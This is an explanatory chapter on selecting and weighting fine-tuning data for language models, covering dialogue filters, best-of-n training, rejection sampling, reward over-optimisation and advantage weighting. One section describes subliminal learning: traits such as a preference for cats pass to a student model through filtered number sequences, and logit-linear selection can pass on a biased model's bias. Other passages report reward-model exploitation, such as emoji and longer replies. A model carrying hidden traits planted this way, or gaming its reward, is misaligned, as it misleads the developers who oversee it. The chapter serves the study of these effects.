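Later turns in a conversation can be worse than earlier ones. In the recipe from *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for a Japanese family of models, a judge grades each turn separately on five dimensions, and a turn must score 5 on all of them. If the second reply fails, the developers keep only the first turn. For the Smoltalk-Chinese dataset, described in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025), a judge scored only the user's first message for clarity and coherence. Keeping conversations that scored above 3 left about 70,000. This filter removes confusing questions but not bad answers. Deita adds up the complexity scores of all turns, so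 a conversation with three turns that each score 3 ranks above one with two turns that each score 4.

Some faults don't show in any single turn, such as a conversation that drifts away from the user's problem or ends in a long exchange of pleasantries. Li, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, therefore score whole conversations. Their system, MDS, averages the embeddings of the user's messages and sorts the conversations into 1,000 clusters, so that common topics can't crowd out rare ones. Within each cluster it repeatedly picks the conversation with the highest value of

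0.5 × (similarity to the cluster's centre) − 0.5 × (similarity to the closest conversation already picked)

A typical conversation with similarities of 0.9 and 0.95 scores −0.025, so it ranks below a less typical one with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5, which scores 0.1.

MDS keeps half of each cluster and has a language model check whether the form of each answer suits the question, for example steps for a how-to request. It ranks the remaining conversations by the entities (roughly, the things and names) in each reply:

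(share of the reply's entities that the user has mentioned) + (share that no earlier reply has mentioned)

If a user asks about rice and the reply mentions rice, a toxin and a fridge, the reply scores 1/3 + 3/3 ≈ 1.33. If the user then asks about pasta and the reply mentions pasta and the toxin, that reply scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. MDS averages these scores over the conversation. A reply scores higher for staying on the subject and adding something new, whether or not it is true.

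Li and colleagues chose 10,000 conversations from Baize, a synthetic chat corpus, and compared ten options, including random selection, all the data and no fine-tuning. Across 12 measurements, MDS had an average rank of 1.25 with both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Selecting conversations by a single overall score from an LLM judge gave average ranks of 6.00 and 4.67, slightly better than random selection at 6.92 and 5.58.

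The differences were small in absolute terms. On one benchmark, GPT-4o gave the Llama model 8.16 out of 10 after training on the MDS selection, 8.00 after training on random conversations and 8.04 with no fine-tuning. On another, training on random conversations reduced the model's score from 7.12 to 6.58, while training on the MDS selection left it at 7.12. Part of the benefit of selection was therefore avoiding damage from a corpus that could do little to improve these models.

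### Comparisons with random samples

Developers of deployed models often choose hundreds of thousands of examples from pools of millions. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested selection methods on a pool of 5.8 million examples and on a random subset of it. In the first experiment, they chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them and averaged the results.

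| Selection method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Text that most surprises the model | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD: replies that the question does least to predict | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Several methods did worse with more data to choose from, possibly because a larger pool contains more of the odd examples that a flawed score ranks highly. RDS+ improved, but it selects for similarity to a target task rather than for quality. It needs some examples of that task, represents every text by the model's internal activations, and picks the training examples whose activations are most similar to those of the target examples.

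When Ivison and colleagues chose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks, RDS+ averaged 50.9, within 0.1 points of training on the whole pool, while balanced random selection averaged 47.5. RDS+ averaged only 47.8 when the target examples were real user chats from WildChat. IFD scored higher than the random sample on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark (57.4 compared with 43.2), but far lower on reading comprehension (17.0 compared with 87.9), so a developer who tested only chat would have missed this weakness.

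Scoring also takes computation. Ivison and colleagues use the estimate that training on a token takes about three times as much computation as scoring it with a model of the same size. Scoring 5.8 million examples therefore takes nearly 100 times as much computation as two training passes over 10,000 of them, if the examples are of similar length. The same computation would be enough for two training passes over almost a million random examples. RDS+ became worth the extra computation at about 326,000 selected examples.

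These experiments included no reward models or LLM judges, so they don't show that such filters fail at scale. Other comparisons suggest that a random sample is hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested methods that chose 10,000 or 50,000 examples from large, varied pools. None consistently exceeded random selection by more than 1% on average, although five random runs may be too few to detect a modest gain. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) found that methods that worked on one dataset, budget or benchmark often failed on another, and that selection could cost more than training on everything. In *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), random samples often beat examples chosen for their difficulty, and training on half of the data gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all of it.

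Filtering helps more when the pool contains a larger share of bad examples. Suppose a scorer keeps 60% of the good examples and 20% of the bad ones. If 30% of the pool is good, the filtered set is 56% good. If 90% of the pool is good, filtering raises the share only to 96%. Deita's quality scorer also gained more over random selection in the dirty pool (0.74 points) than in the clean one (0.35). Many public datasets have already been filtered. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that 85% of the user inputs in SmolTalk, a widely used chat dataset, already rate as good or excellent.

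A small training budget also favours selection, because the alternative is a small random sample. Developers who can train on everything need a filter only if the examples it drops do harm. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model, compares three versions of its fine-tuning data on the same base model. With about 2.08 million barely processed examples, the model averaged 67.8 on six benchmarks. Removing 12% of them raised the average to 68.0, but one reasoning score rose by 6.6 points while a coding score fell by 8.8. The strictest filter removed 44.9%, and the paper concludes that quality was more useful than volume. The comparison had no random subset of the same size, so some of the removed data may have been redundant.

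In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Amazon's model on 9.01 million public examples without filtering them by quality score. They checked the examples' format and removed 4,187 that might overlap with the benchmarks. Much of the data came from capable models, and the seven stages of reinforcement learning that followed could correct some of the problems a quality filter would have caught.

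### DEFT

Some filters choose examples by what the current model has yet to learn. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DEFT*, do this for preference data with a score based on word frequencies. They count how often each token v occurs in the chosen and the rejected replies of the whole dataset, and take the difference:

d(v) = (v's share of all tokens in chosen replies) − (v's share of all tokens in rejected replies)

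For each example, they then compute the average log-probability ℓ(v) that the model gives to v across the positions of the reply. The example's distribution reward is

R = Σ d(v) × ℓ(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose "throw" has d = 0.002, "fine" has d = −0.002 and all other tokens have 0. If the model's average log-probabilities on the rice question are −6 for "throw" and −4 for "fine", then R = −0.012 + 0.008 = −0.004. If they are the other way round, R = 0.004. DEFT keeps the examples with the lowest R, where the model leans towards the vocabulary of rejected replies. It also adds R to the training objective, to move the model towards the preferred vocabulary. Because d is only a count of words, it can't distinguish "it's not fine, throw it away" from "it's fine, do not throw it away".

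Zhu and colleagues added ChatGPT's replies to HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and then kept 5% of the extended dataset. Training on this subset took about 3 hours instead of 49. Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO and scored by a separate reward model, averaged 70.6 with all the data, 72.4 with the subset, and 72.7 with the subset when R was also in the objective. The helpfulness score rose from 69.3 to 73.1, but the harmlessness score fell from 74.2 to 71.5.

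On MT-Bench, full DEFT raised the DPO model's score from 5.55 to 7.53. The gain is surprisingly large, since the same procedure added only 0.27 points with PRO, another preference-training method. Zhu and colleagues also found that their filter did better than two others that kept the same number of examples. They didn't report results for a random 5% sample, which would be the most informative comparison given how well random samples do elsewhere.

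### Traits that pass through clean data

Filtering replies by their text can remove visible faults, but a model can also pick up traits that don't show in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student often answers "cat". A quality filter would have no basis for rejecting the training examples, because they are valid number sequences.

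Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to a shared starting point. If teacher and student begin with the same parameters, a training step towards the teacher's outputs also tends to make the student more like the teacher in other respects. They found no transfer between independently initialised models. In practice, teacher and student often share a starting point, since developers train new versions of a model on replies from earlier ones.

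More recent work suggests that a shared base model greatly strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what small Pythia teacher and student models had in common. A run passed if the student was more likely to name the target animal than every control student was. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of runs passed, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those that did. When initialisation and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% passed, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

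Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often it had used each number. Pythia models still showed 40–92% of the effect, and OLMo models 5–36%. That part of the signal lies in the statistics of the whole dataset, so a filter that scores one example at a time can't detect it.

The effect can depend on the training method and the system prompt. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights, but not when they trained all the weights. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues dispute that LoRA is necessary, because they observed transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all its weights.

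*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes logit-linear selection, a technique that transfers a teacher model's preference by choosing among existing examples instead of generating new ones. Filtering conversations with a biased model could therefore pass on its bias, even if every conversation it keeps is harmless.

Persona vectors offer a way to screen data by its likely effect on the model. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, and Lambert notes that developers can extract one automatically from a description of the trait. To screen a training example, they compare the activations for its reply with those for the model's own reply to the same context:

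shift = (average activation for the training reply − average activation for the model's own reply) · v

where v is the persona vector. A large positive shift suggests that training on the example would strengthen the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that such directions form within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining and remain largely effective for steering the finished chat model.

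Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, tested the screening on real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Models fine-tuned on the examples with the largest shifts showed more of the trait than models fine-tuned on random examples, even after an LLM judge had removed conversations that openly displayed the trait. The model must generate a new reply for every context, and the method detects only traits for which developers have made a vector.

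## Sampling several replies and training on the best

When a conversation dataset has no good answer to a question, developers can train the model on the best of its own replies. They sample n replies to each context, score them with a reward model, and fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring one with the ordinary supervised loss. They can then repeat the process with the fine-tuned model. Choosing the highest-scoring reply is called best-of-n selection, and papers on language models often call the whole procedure rejection sampling.

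Developers can also use best-of-n selection without any training, by generating n replies to each user and sending the best. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques. Generating n replies multiplies the computation needed for every answer, whereas training on the selected replies is meant to achieve a similar improvement with a single reply.

### One round on the rice question

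Suppose the model gives each of the four rice replies with a probability of 25%, and the developers draw four times. The draws won't always include A, the full warning with a reward of 2. The chance of at least one A is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The developers keep D, the dangerous advice, only if all four draws are D, which happens 0.4% of the time. In general, the chance that reply y is the one they keep is

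P(y is kept) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower.

| Reply | Reward | Original model | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 25% | 68.4% | 99.0% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 25.4% | 1.0% |
| C | 0 | 25% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| D | −1 | 25% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning the model to match the best-of-4 column raises its average reward from 0.5 to 1.62. Selection only makes the model more likely to give the best replies it can already write, so if it never wrote A, repeated rounds would end with it writing B.

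### Best per context or best overall

When there are many contexts, developers can keep the best reply to each one, or pool all the replies and keep the highest-scoring ones. Suppose they also draw four replies to a tax question, with rewards of 0.5, 0, −1 and −2, and want to keep two replies in total. Choosing per context keeps A and the best tax reply, while choosing from the pool keeps A and B and no tax reply. Lambert gives a larger example with five prompts and four replies each, where keeping the five highest-scoring replies drops one prompt and uses another twice.

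The pooled ranking favours easy contexts because the dialogue model tends to write several good replies to them. Like a single cut-off for a whole corpus, it also favours contexts to which the reward model gives unjustifiably high scores. Both biases shift training away from what the dialogue model does badly towards what it already does well.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, ranked the replies to each prompt separately, so that an error shifting all of a prompt's rewards together would not change the ranking. They tested this by adding random errors to the rewards, including shared shifts of this kind. Their method, reward-ranked fine-tuning, was hardly affected, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the size of the reward, learned much more slowly.

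Per-context selection keeps one reply even when all the sampled replies are bad, so a developer might add a minimum score. Lambert suggests training a control model on a randomly chosen reply to each prompt. If training on the best replies doesn't produce a better model than this control, the reward model isn't contributing anything.

### How far selection moves the model

The usual measure of how much selection changes a model is the KL divergence between the selected replies and the original policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

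KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Many earlier papers had treated the right-hand side as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues also show that the reward model scores the selected reply above one drawn without selection at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

| Samples per context (n) | Limit on divergence (nats, the unit for natural logarithms) | Limit on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
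| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

The formula comes from giving each reply a percentile u according to its reward. The percentile of an ordinary draw is uniform between 0 and 1, while that of the highest of n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between these two distributions is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected draws, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is exact if every percentile belongs to a different reply. If a reply is common enough to cover a range of percentiles, the calculation also includes differences within that range, even though the text is the same. Merging the percentiles that share a reply can only lower the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound.

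The rice model has only four replies, so the gap between the actual shift and the bound is noticeable. Best-of-4 shifts the model by 0.59 nats, against a bound of 0.64. Best-of-64 almost always gives A, a shift of log 4 = 1.39 nats, while the bound is 3.17. The bound is nearly exact for long replies, because they rarely repeat word for word. If no reply has a probability above one in a million, the gap for n = 16 is at most 0.0005 nats.

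The bound applies to the selected replies. A model fine-tuned on them matches them only approximately, and the training can also change how the model answers other questions.

### RAFT, ReST and Llama 2

Dong and colleagues ran the loop on LLaMA 7B with HH-RLHF, the public collection of human comparisons. They first fine-tuned LLaMA on the preferred replies and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters. In each round, LLaMA wrote 8, 16 or 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it for two epochs on the best ones. With 32 replies per prompt, each round generated 65,536 replies and kept 2,048. Runs converged after roughly 10 to 18 rounds.

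The table shows results for different numbers of samples and different temperatures (a higher temperature makes sampling more random). Variety is the share of two-word sequences in the test replies that are distinct.

| Model | Average reward | Variety | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.77 | 0.250 | 145 |
| Best of 8, temperature 0.7 | 2.20 | 0.230 | 161 |
| Best of 8, temperature 0.85 | 2.18 | 0.237 | 158 |
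| Best of 8, temperature 1.0 | 2.14 | 0.263 | 146 |
| Best of 32, temperature 0.85 | 2.33 | 0.245 | 150 |
| Best of 32, temperature 1.0 | 2.29 | 0.258 | 156 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 0.262 | 128 |

Going from 8 to 32 samples raised the reward by only 0.15. This fits the theory, in which the possible gain from selection grows with the square root of log n, where n is the number of samples. Training captured only part of the gain from selection, since a single reply from any of these trained models scored lower, on average, than the best of the starting model's replies at the same settings.

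People who compared replies to 100 prompts preferred the best-of-32 model 66 times and the PPO model in the table 14 times, with 20 ties. The best-of-32 model's lead over a PPO model with a weaker penalty on drift was smaller, at 44 to 32. The comparison was somewhat uneven because memory limits forced Dong and colleagues to train PPO with LoRA, while RAFT updated all the weights.

In another experiment, the larger LLaMA model wrote the replies and GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on the best ones. GPT-Neo's reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74, compared with 0.21 when it trained on its own best replies. This avoids the limit in the rice example, because a stronger model may write the good reply that the weaker one never would.

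Sampling takes the most compute in the loop, so *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Le Paine and colleagues, 2023) uses each batch of samples several times. In a "Grow" step, the model generates many outputs for each input. In the "Improve" steps, the researchers train it on the outputs above a reward threshold, then raise the threshold and train again on the smaller set that remains. They scaled rewards to run from 0 to 1 and used thresholds between 0.7 and 0.99. Because the same threshold applies to all inputs, ReST is closer to ranking all the samples together than to choosing the best reply for each context.

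The experiments were on translation. From German to English, the average reward (here out of 100) was 70.9 after supervised training, 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and 83.1 after a second Grow step with three Improve steps. PPO with about as much data as a single Grow step reached 71.6. Picking the best of several outputs also took fewer samples with the ReST models. The best of fewer than 10 samples from the strongest ReST model matched the best of 200 from the supervised model. Human raters scored every version of ReST above the supervised model, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model and scored a version with a single Grow step highest.

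Meta used the loop for Llama 2-Chat in 2023, through several rounds of new human comparisons and new reward models. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates, and the smaller models trained on its selected replies. Up to the fourth of five versions, Meta used only this method for preference training. After that, it also ran PPO on the resulting model. The best sampling temperature changed from version to version. For a version that had already been through preference training, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples. Meta's published curves show that the gap between the best and the median reward widens with more samples, but they don't measure how much training on the best replies improved people's ratings of the model.

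In his 2026 textbook, Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference training. Developers can use it after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Statistical rejection sampling

Best-of-n selection looks only at rank. If a fifth rice reply, just as good as A, had a reward of 1.9, the developers would discard it whenever A was among the draws, even though a difference of 0.1 is well within a reward model's error. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, propose a softer rule, known as RSO. For each candidate, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and accept the reply if

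u < exp((r − r_max) / β)

where r is the reply's reward and r_max is the highest reward among the candidates they haven't yet accepted. With β = 0.5, the value they mostly used, the first pass over the rice replies accepts A with certainty, B with a probability of 13.5%, C with 1.8% and D with 0.2%. The extra reply with a reward of 1.9 has an 82% chance.

The rule makes the accepted replies follow π₀ × exp(r / β) / Z, the optimal policy for the objective that DPO starts from. As β approaches 0, the rule accepts only the top reply, so best-of-n is the extreme case in which developers trust the reward model completely. As β grows, the rule accepts every reply. Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and got the best results with 0.5, even when the replies were scored by the reward model used for selection.

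For each prompt, 64 replies were sampled and the rule was used to choose 8. The reward model labeled pairs of these, and a model with 770 million parameters was trained on the labeled pairs with the DPO loss. The table reports a language model's comparisons of the trained model's output with the reference replies in the dataset.

| Method | Wins in dialogue | Wins in summarising |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT (one round) | 25.0% | 53.8% |
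| ReST (one round) | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| DPO on the original human comparisons | 24.0% | 67.7% |
| DPO loss on pairs of ordinary samples | 39.6% | 69.0% |
| DPO loss on pairs chosen by RSO | 41.0% | 71.9% |

In dialogue, nearly all the improvement over DPO came from replacing the original pairs with the model's own samples, and the acceptance rule added 1.4 points. RAFT did better than ReST on both tasks, which supports choosing the best reply for each context, although each method ran for only one round and ReST used only one threshold.

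Human raters saw a larger benefit from the rule. When shown one dialogue reply from each of the three DPO-style models, they chose RSO's as the best 31% of the time, compared with 22% for the model trained on ordinary samples and 15% for the model trained on the original human comparisons. For summaries, the figures were 48%, 10% and 21%. Raters therefore preferred the summaries from the model trained on the original comparisons to those from the model trained on ordinary samples, though the automatic judge had scored the latter slightly higher.

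### Over-optimising the reward model

The highest-scoring of many replies is often one whose score is too high. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. Then the expected gain in true quality is

(gain in score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the replies' quality and the error in their scores vary equally, half of the apparent gain from selection is real. More selection would still improve the replies, but by less than their scores suggest.

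Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that true quality can actually fall. Measuring it with people would have been too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected replies with a small model and scored the result with the gold one. For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold reward followed

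R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

Here α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β (unrelated to the β in DPO and RSO) how quickly the errors catch up. The gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.25 for illustration, and using the formula for the divergence of best-of-n, gives these values:

| Samples per context | Divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
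|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

By these numbers, going from 4 samples to 16 brings a large benefit, while going from 64 to 147 brings almost none. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, though the gold model is only a substitute for human judgment.

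Errors that are rare among ordinary replies can become common among the selected ones. In an early run of RAFT, the reward model mistakenly gave high scores to replies with emoji and # signs, and the trained model soon used them throughout its answers. Dong and colleagues noticed the problem because the selected replies became less varied. Since these replies were stored in a dataset, they could clean or delete the affected ones before training, which is harder when reinforcement learning updates the model continuously.

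Better reward models delay the decline in gold reward. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policy size had almost no effect on where the gold reward peaked. In reinforcement learning, penalizing divergence acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

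Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of selection depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of all possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution. They prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible replies that would suit a given prompt. Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.001 and M = 100,000. The logarithm is then 5.3, so a divergence above 5.3 nats, or about 550 samples per context, can't raise the ceiling of 3.26. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to only 3.90.

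Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, for reward models of three sizes and for both noisy and clean labels. In practice, this means allowing more divergence as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows, and not expecting much from additional comparisons of the same kind.

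Comparisons between the latest model's replies may be more useful. A reward model learns from the replies of older models but has to judge those of newer ones, so Meta kept collecting comparisons between replies from its latest version of Llama 2-Chat. Gulcehre and colleagues recommend doing the same between Grow steps, which might reduce the mismatch between reward and human ratings, but they didn't test it. Stopping training early is a precaution that takes less work. In further tests by Dong and colleagues with weak reward models, the gold reward usually fell once the weak model's score had levelled off or was rising much more slowly.

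### Growing length

In the HH-RLHF data that Dong and colleagues used, the replies people preferred were about 7% longer than the rejected ones (154 against 144 on average). A reward model can learn from this to score long replies higher, and repeatedly training on the top-scoring replies can then make the dialogue model's replies longer. Every version of RAFT in the table above wrote longer replies than the starting model. The increase ranged from less than 1% to 11% and was largest at the lowest temperature. Some of the extra text may have been useful detail, so length alone doesn't show that anything went wrong.

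Correcting for length during training doesn't reliably prevent over-optimisation. For DPO and similar methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't stop the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models allowed less divergence, relied more on length.

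### What repeated rounds do to variety

After one round of best-of-n, the chance that a reply scores no higher than y is F(y)ⁿ, and each further round raises this to the power n again. If the model learns each round's distribution perfectly, t rounds are therefore equivalent to choosing the best of nᵗ replies from the original model. For the rice question, two rounds of best-of-4 give the results in the best-of-16 column, with A at 99%. Ten rounds of best-of-32 would be equivalent to choosing the best of about 10¹⁵ replies.

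In this idealised process, only replies with the top reward remain. A reply with a reward of 1.9 also disappears, though later than the dangerous one. RSO's softer rule narrows the distribution too if developers repeat it with samples from each new model, because t rounds with β have the same effect as one round with β/t. After ten rounds with β = 0.5, the reply at 1.9 would be only 14% as common as A if the original model wrote both equally often.

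RAFT trains only briefly on one batch of prompts in each round, so the model never fully matches the selected replies. After 10 or more rounds at a temperature of 0.85, variety was down by only 2% to 5%. At a temperature of 1.0, it was higher than before training. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the reward by 0.05 points with 8 samples, but drawing 32 samples more than made up for the loss. Dong and colleagues warn that the model may produce strange symbols at still higher temperatures. The variety figures count word sequences across different prompts, so a model could score well while giving almost the same answer each time someone asks a particular question.

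Another remedy is to keep some of the original data in every round. If half of the training examples for the rice question always come from the original model, A settles at about 61% instead of approaching 100%. But D stays at 12.5%, so the original data needs filtering as well. ReST keeps the original human translations in its training mix and applies the same reward threshold to them.

Meta had a related problem with Llama 2-Chat. It trained the third version only on selected replies from the second, and the third version was worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta also trained on the best replies from all earlier rounds. It reported a considerable improvement but gave no figures.

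The loop can also damage skills that the reward model doesn't measure. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, applied the loop to OpenLLaMA 3B and tested the model on other tasks during training. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. They compared several remedies, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and LoRA. All of them reduced the forgetting but also lowered the reward.

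The best trade-off came from averaging the model's weights from before and after the loop:

θ = (1 − a) × θ_before + a × θ_after

With a = 0.5, for example, every weight lies halfway between its old and new values. Averaging requires no further training, and developers can try several values of a to choose how much reward to give up to recover lost skills. Lin and colleagues also tried mixing in pretraining text, up to four times as much as the preference data. That did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, possibly because even the largest amount covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

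## Weighting replies by reward and learning from bad ones

Best-of-n selection trains on one reply per context and discards the rest, including good runners-up. Developers can instead keep every sampled reply and give better ones more weight in the loss. They can also train on the bad ones as examples of what to avoid.

### The exponential weight

One choice of weight follows from the objective behind DPO, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence from the original policy π₀. Its solution, given earlier without proof, is

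π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

To see why, solve this equation for r and put the result into the objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes

(average of r under π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the best policy is the one that makes the last term zero, which is π*.

Developers can't easily draw samples from π*, but they have samples from π₀. They therefore fit the model by minimising the divergence in the other direction, KL(π* ‖ π). Apart from a constant, this equals

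−(1 / Z(x)) × (average of exp(r(x, y) / β) × log π(y | x) under π₀)

This is the weighted supervised loss with w = exp(r/β). *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) used the same derivation to train simulated robots and animals. It built on reward-weighted regression, a method from 2007. RSO targets the same distribution but accepts or rejects each reply instead of weighting it.

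If the original model gives each of the four rice replies 25% of the time, the weights produce these targets:

| Reply | Reward | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 45.5% | 64.4% | 86.5% |
| B | 1 | 27.6% | 23.7% | 11.7% |
| C | 0 | 16.7% | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| D | −1 | 10.2% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Effective sample size | | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The effective sample size in the last row is

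(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. At β = 1, the four weighted replies have an effective sample size of about two. A filter that keeps k examples with equal weight has an effective sample size of k. As β approaches 0, the effective sample size falls to 1 and only the top reply counts, as with RSO.

Weighting replies by reward can greatly reduce the effective size of a large dataset. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the effective share of the data is about exp(−1/β²). A dataset of 100,000 examples then has an effective size of about 37,000 at β = 1 and 1,800 at β = 0.5. Peng, Kumar and colleagues capped the weights because very large ones could destabilise training.

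Training code usually leaves out the factor 1/Z(x), so the weights, like a single cut-off, depend on how the reward model scores different topics. At β = 1, if it scores a topic two points too low, replies on that topic get about a seventh of the weight they should. Subtracting the expected reward for each context, which gives the reply's advantage, removes most of this effect without changing the relative weights of replies to the same context. In the simulated control experiments, using advantages instead of rewards improved the results considerably.

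### Logged replies and A-LoL

A logged conversation normally has only one reply to each context, so developers can't average over several to find the expected reward. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, train a small network to predict it. Their method, A-LoL, starts by fine-tuning a reference model on the logs. This model answers held-out prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and the network learns to predict the score from the context alone. A-LoL then drops every logged reply that scores below the prediction V(x), and trains on the others with the weight

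w = (r(x, y) − V(x)) × π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

where π_ref is the reference model. For the rice question, V is 0.5 if the reference model gives all four replies equally often. The advantages are 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B, −0.5 for C and −1.5 for D, so A-LoL drops C and D. A has three times the weight of B in the formula. Because A-LoL also draws training examples in proportion to their advantage, A starts out counting nine times as much.

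The last factor in the weight is the importance ratio. Training aims to raise the average reward of the current model's replies, but the replies in the data come from elsewhere. Multiplying by the ratio turns an average over the replies in the data into an average over the current model's replies. Without it, training improves only the lower bound described earlier, which becomes less accurate as the model changes.

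Exponential weights need a similar correction when another model wrote the replies. Suppose an older model gave A 10% of the time, B and C 20% each, and D 50%. Weighting its logs by exp(r) gives targets of 44%, 33%, 12% and 11%, with more than three times as much dangerous advice as in the β = 1 column. Multiplying each weight by π₀(y | x) / μ(y | x), where μ is the older model, restores that column. (Developers can use weights in a similar way to correct for which users press feedback buttons at all.)

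For long replies, however, the ratio is a product of many token ratios. If the current model makes each of 200 tokens 2% more probable, the ratio is 52. A-LoL therefore clips it to a range around 1, which makes the correction only approximate. Developers often don't know the older model's probabilities, so A-LoL instead uses those of the reference model, which has learned to imitate the logs.

Baheti and colleagues tested A-LoL on LLaMA 7B with the preferred replies from HH-RLHF. The method dropped about a third of these replies. They scored the results with a larger reward model than the one used in training.

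| Training | Average reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| More supervised fine-tuning | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighted by reward | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| Weighted by advantage, without the ratio | 56.4 | 40.7 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| DPO, which also uses the rejected replies | 58.6 | 66.7 |

Switching from rewards to advantages helped more than adding the ratio. DPO had the highest reward but also much longer replies. When people compared the models' replies with the preferred ones in the dataset, they judged A-LoL's more helpful 53.5% of the time and less helpful 30.7% of the time. For DPO, the figures were 47.8% and 42.8%. The two methods did about equally well on safety, based on fewer than 50 comparisons per model.

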